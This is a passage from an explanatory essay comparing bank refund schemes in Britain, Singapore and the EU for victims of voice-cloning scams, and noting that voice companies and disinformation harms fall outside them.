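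Somebody must still have breached a duty, so this is not quite liability without fault. But nobody has to argue about what a reasonable bank would have done or split the blame into percentages. The drawback is that a bank that missed one alert pays for the whole loss, while an equally careless phone company pays nothing. The framework is also narrow. The IMDA (2023), Singapore's telecoms regulator, describes it as covering unauthorised transactions, such as when a victim types her password into a fake bank website and the thief moves the money. That would exclude the retiree, who moved her money herself.

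### What the refund rules leave out

For a victim who qualifies, a refund is far better than a lawsuit. A British customer can get her money back in days without knowing that a voice was cloned or which app cloned it, while the retiree might wait years to learn whether her state compensates financial loss at all. A victim's own carelessness could also reduce or defeat an American negligence claim, whereas a British customer who was ordinarily careless still gets her refund, minus a possible £100.

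The drawback of these refund schemes is that they cap the refund and charge whoever is easiest to identify. Charging banks makes some sense, because a bank can delay a suspicious payment, and Frontier's findings suggest that making banks pay does lead them to prevent fraud. But a text-to-speech company that skips its consent check pays nothing under the British or Singaporean scheme. PwC lists hosting services, phone companies and very large platforms among the companies newly covered by the European payment rules, and a firm that only turns text into speech would be hard to fit into any of these categories. Refunds may even protect such companies a little, because a victim who has her money back has no reason to sue, and without lawsuits the courts never decide what these companies owe.

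A bank that has paid thousands of refunds could in principle try to recover them from the voice company. The bank would be a stronger opponent than the retiree because it has records of many victims and money for lawyers. But its loss would also be purely financial, and English courts are about as reluctant as American ones to make a careless stranger pay for that. An easier way, suggested by the European rule for platforms, would be for lawmakers to require a voice company to reimburse the banks if one of them had reported a scammer's account and the company left it open. Banks have been asking for phone and social media companies to share the cost of refunds, and lawmakers could include voice companies too.

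Nothing similar exists for disinformation. Refund rules work because every fraud ends in a payment, which has an exact amount and passes through two banks that a regulator already supervises. The robocall telling New Hampshire Democrats to stay home produced no payment to reverse. In Soares' report, Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the EU's AI Act, says that fines under that law can punish a company without compensating anyone it harmed.
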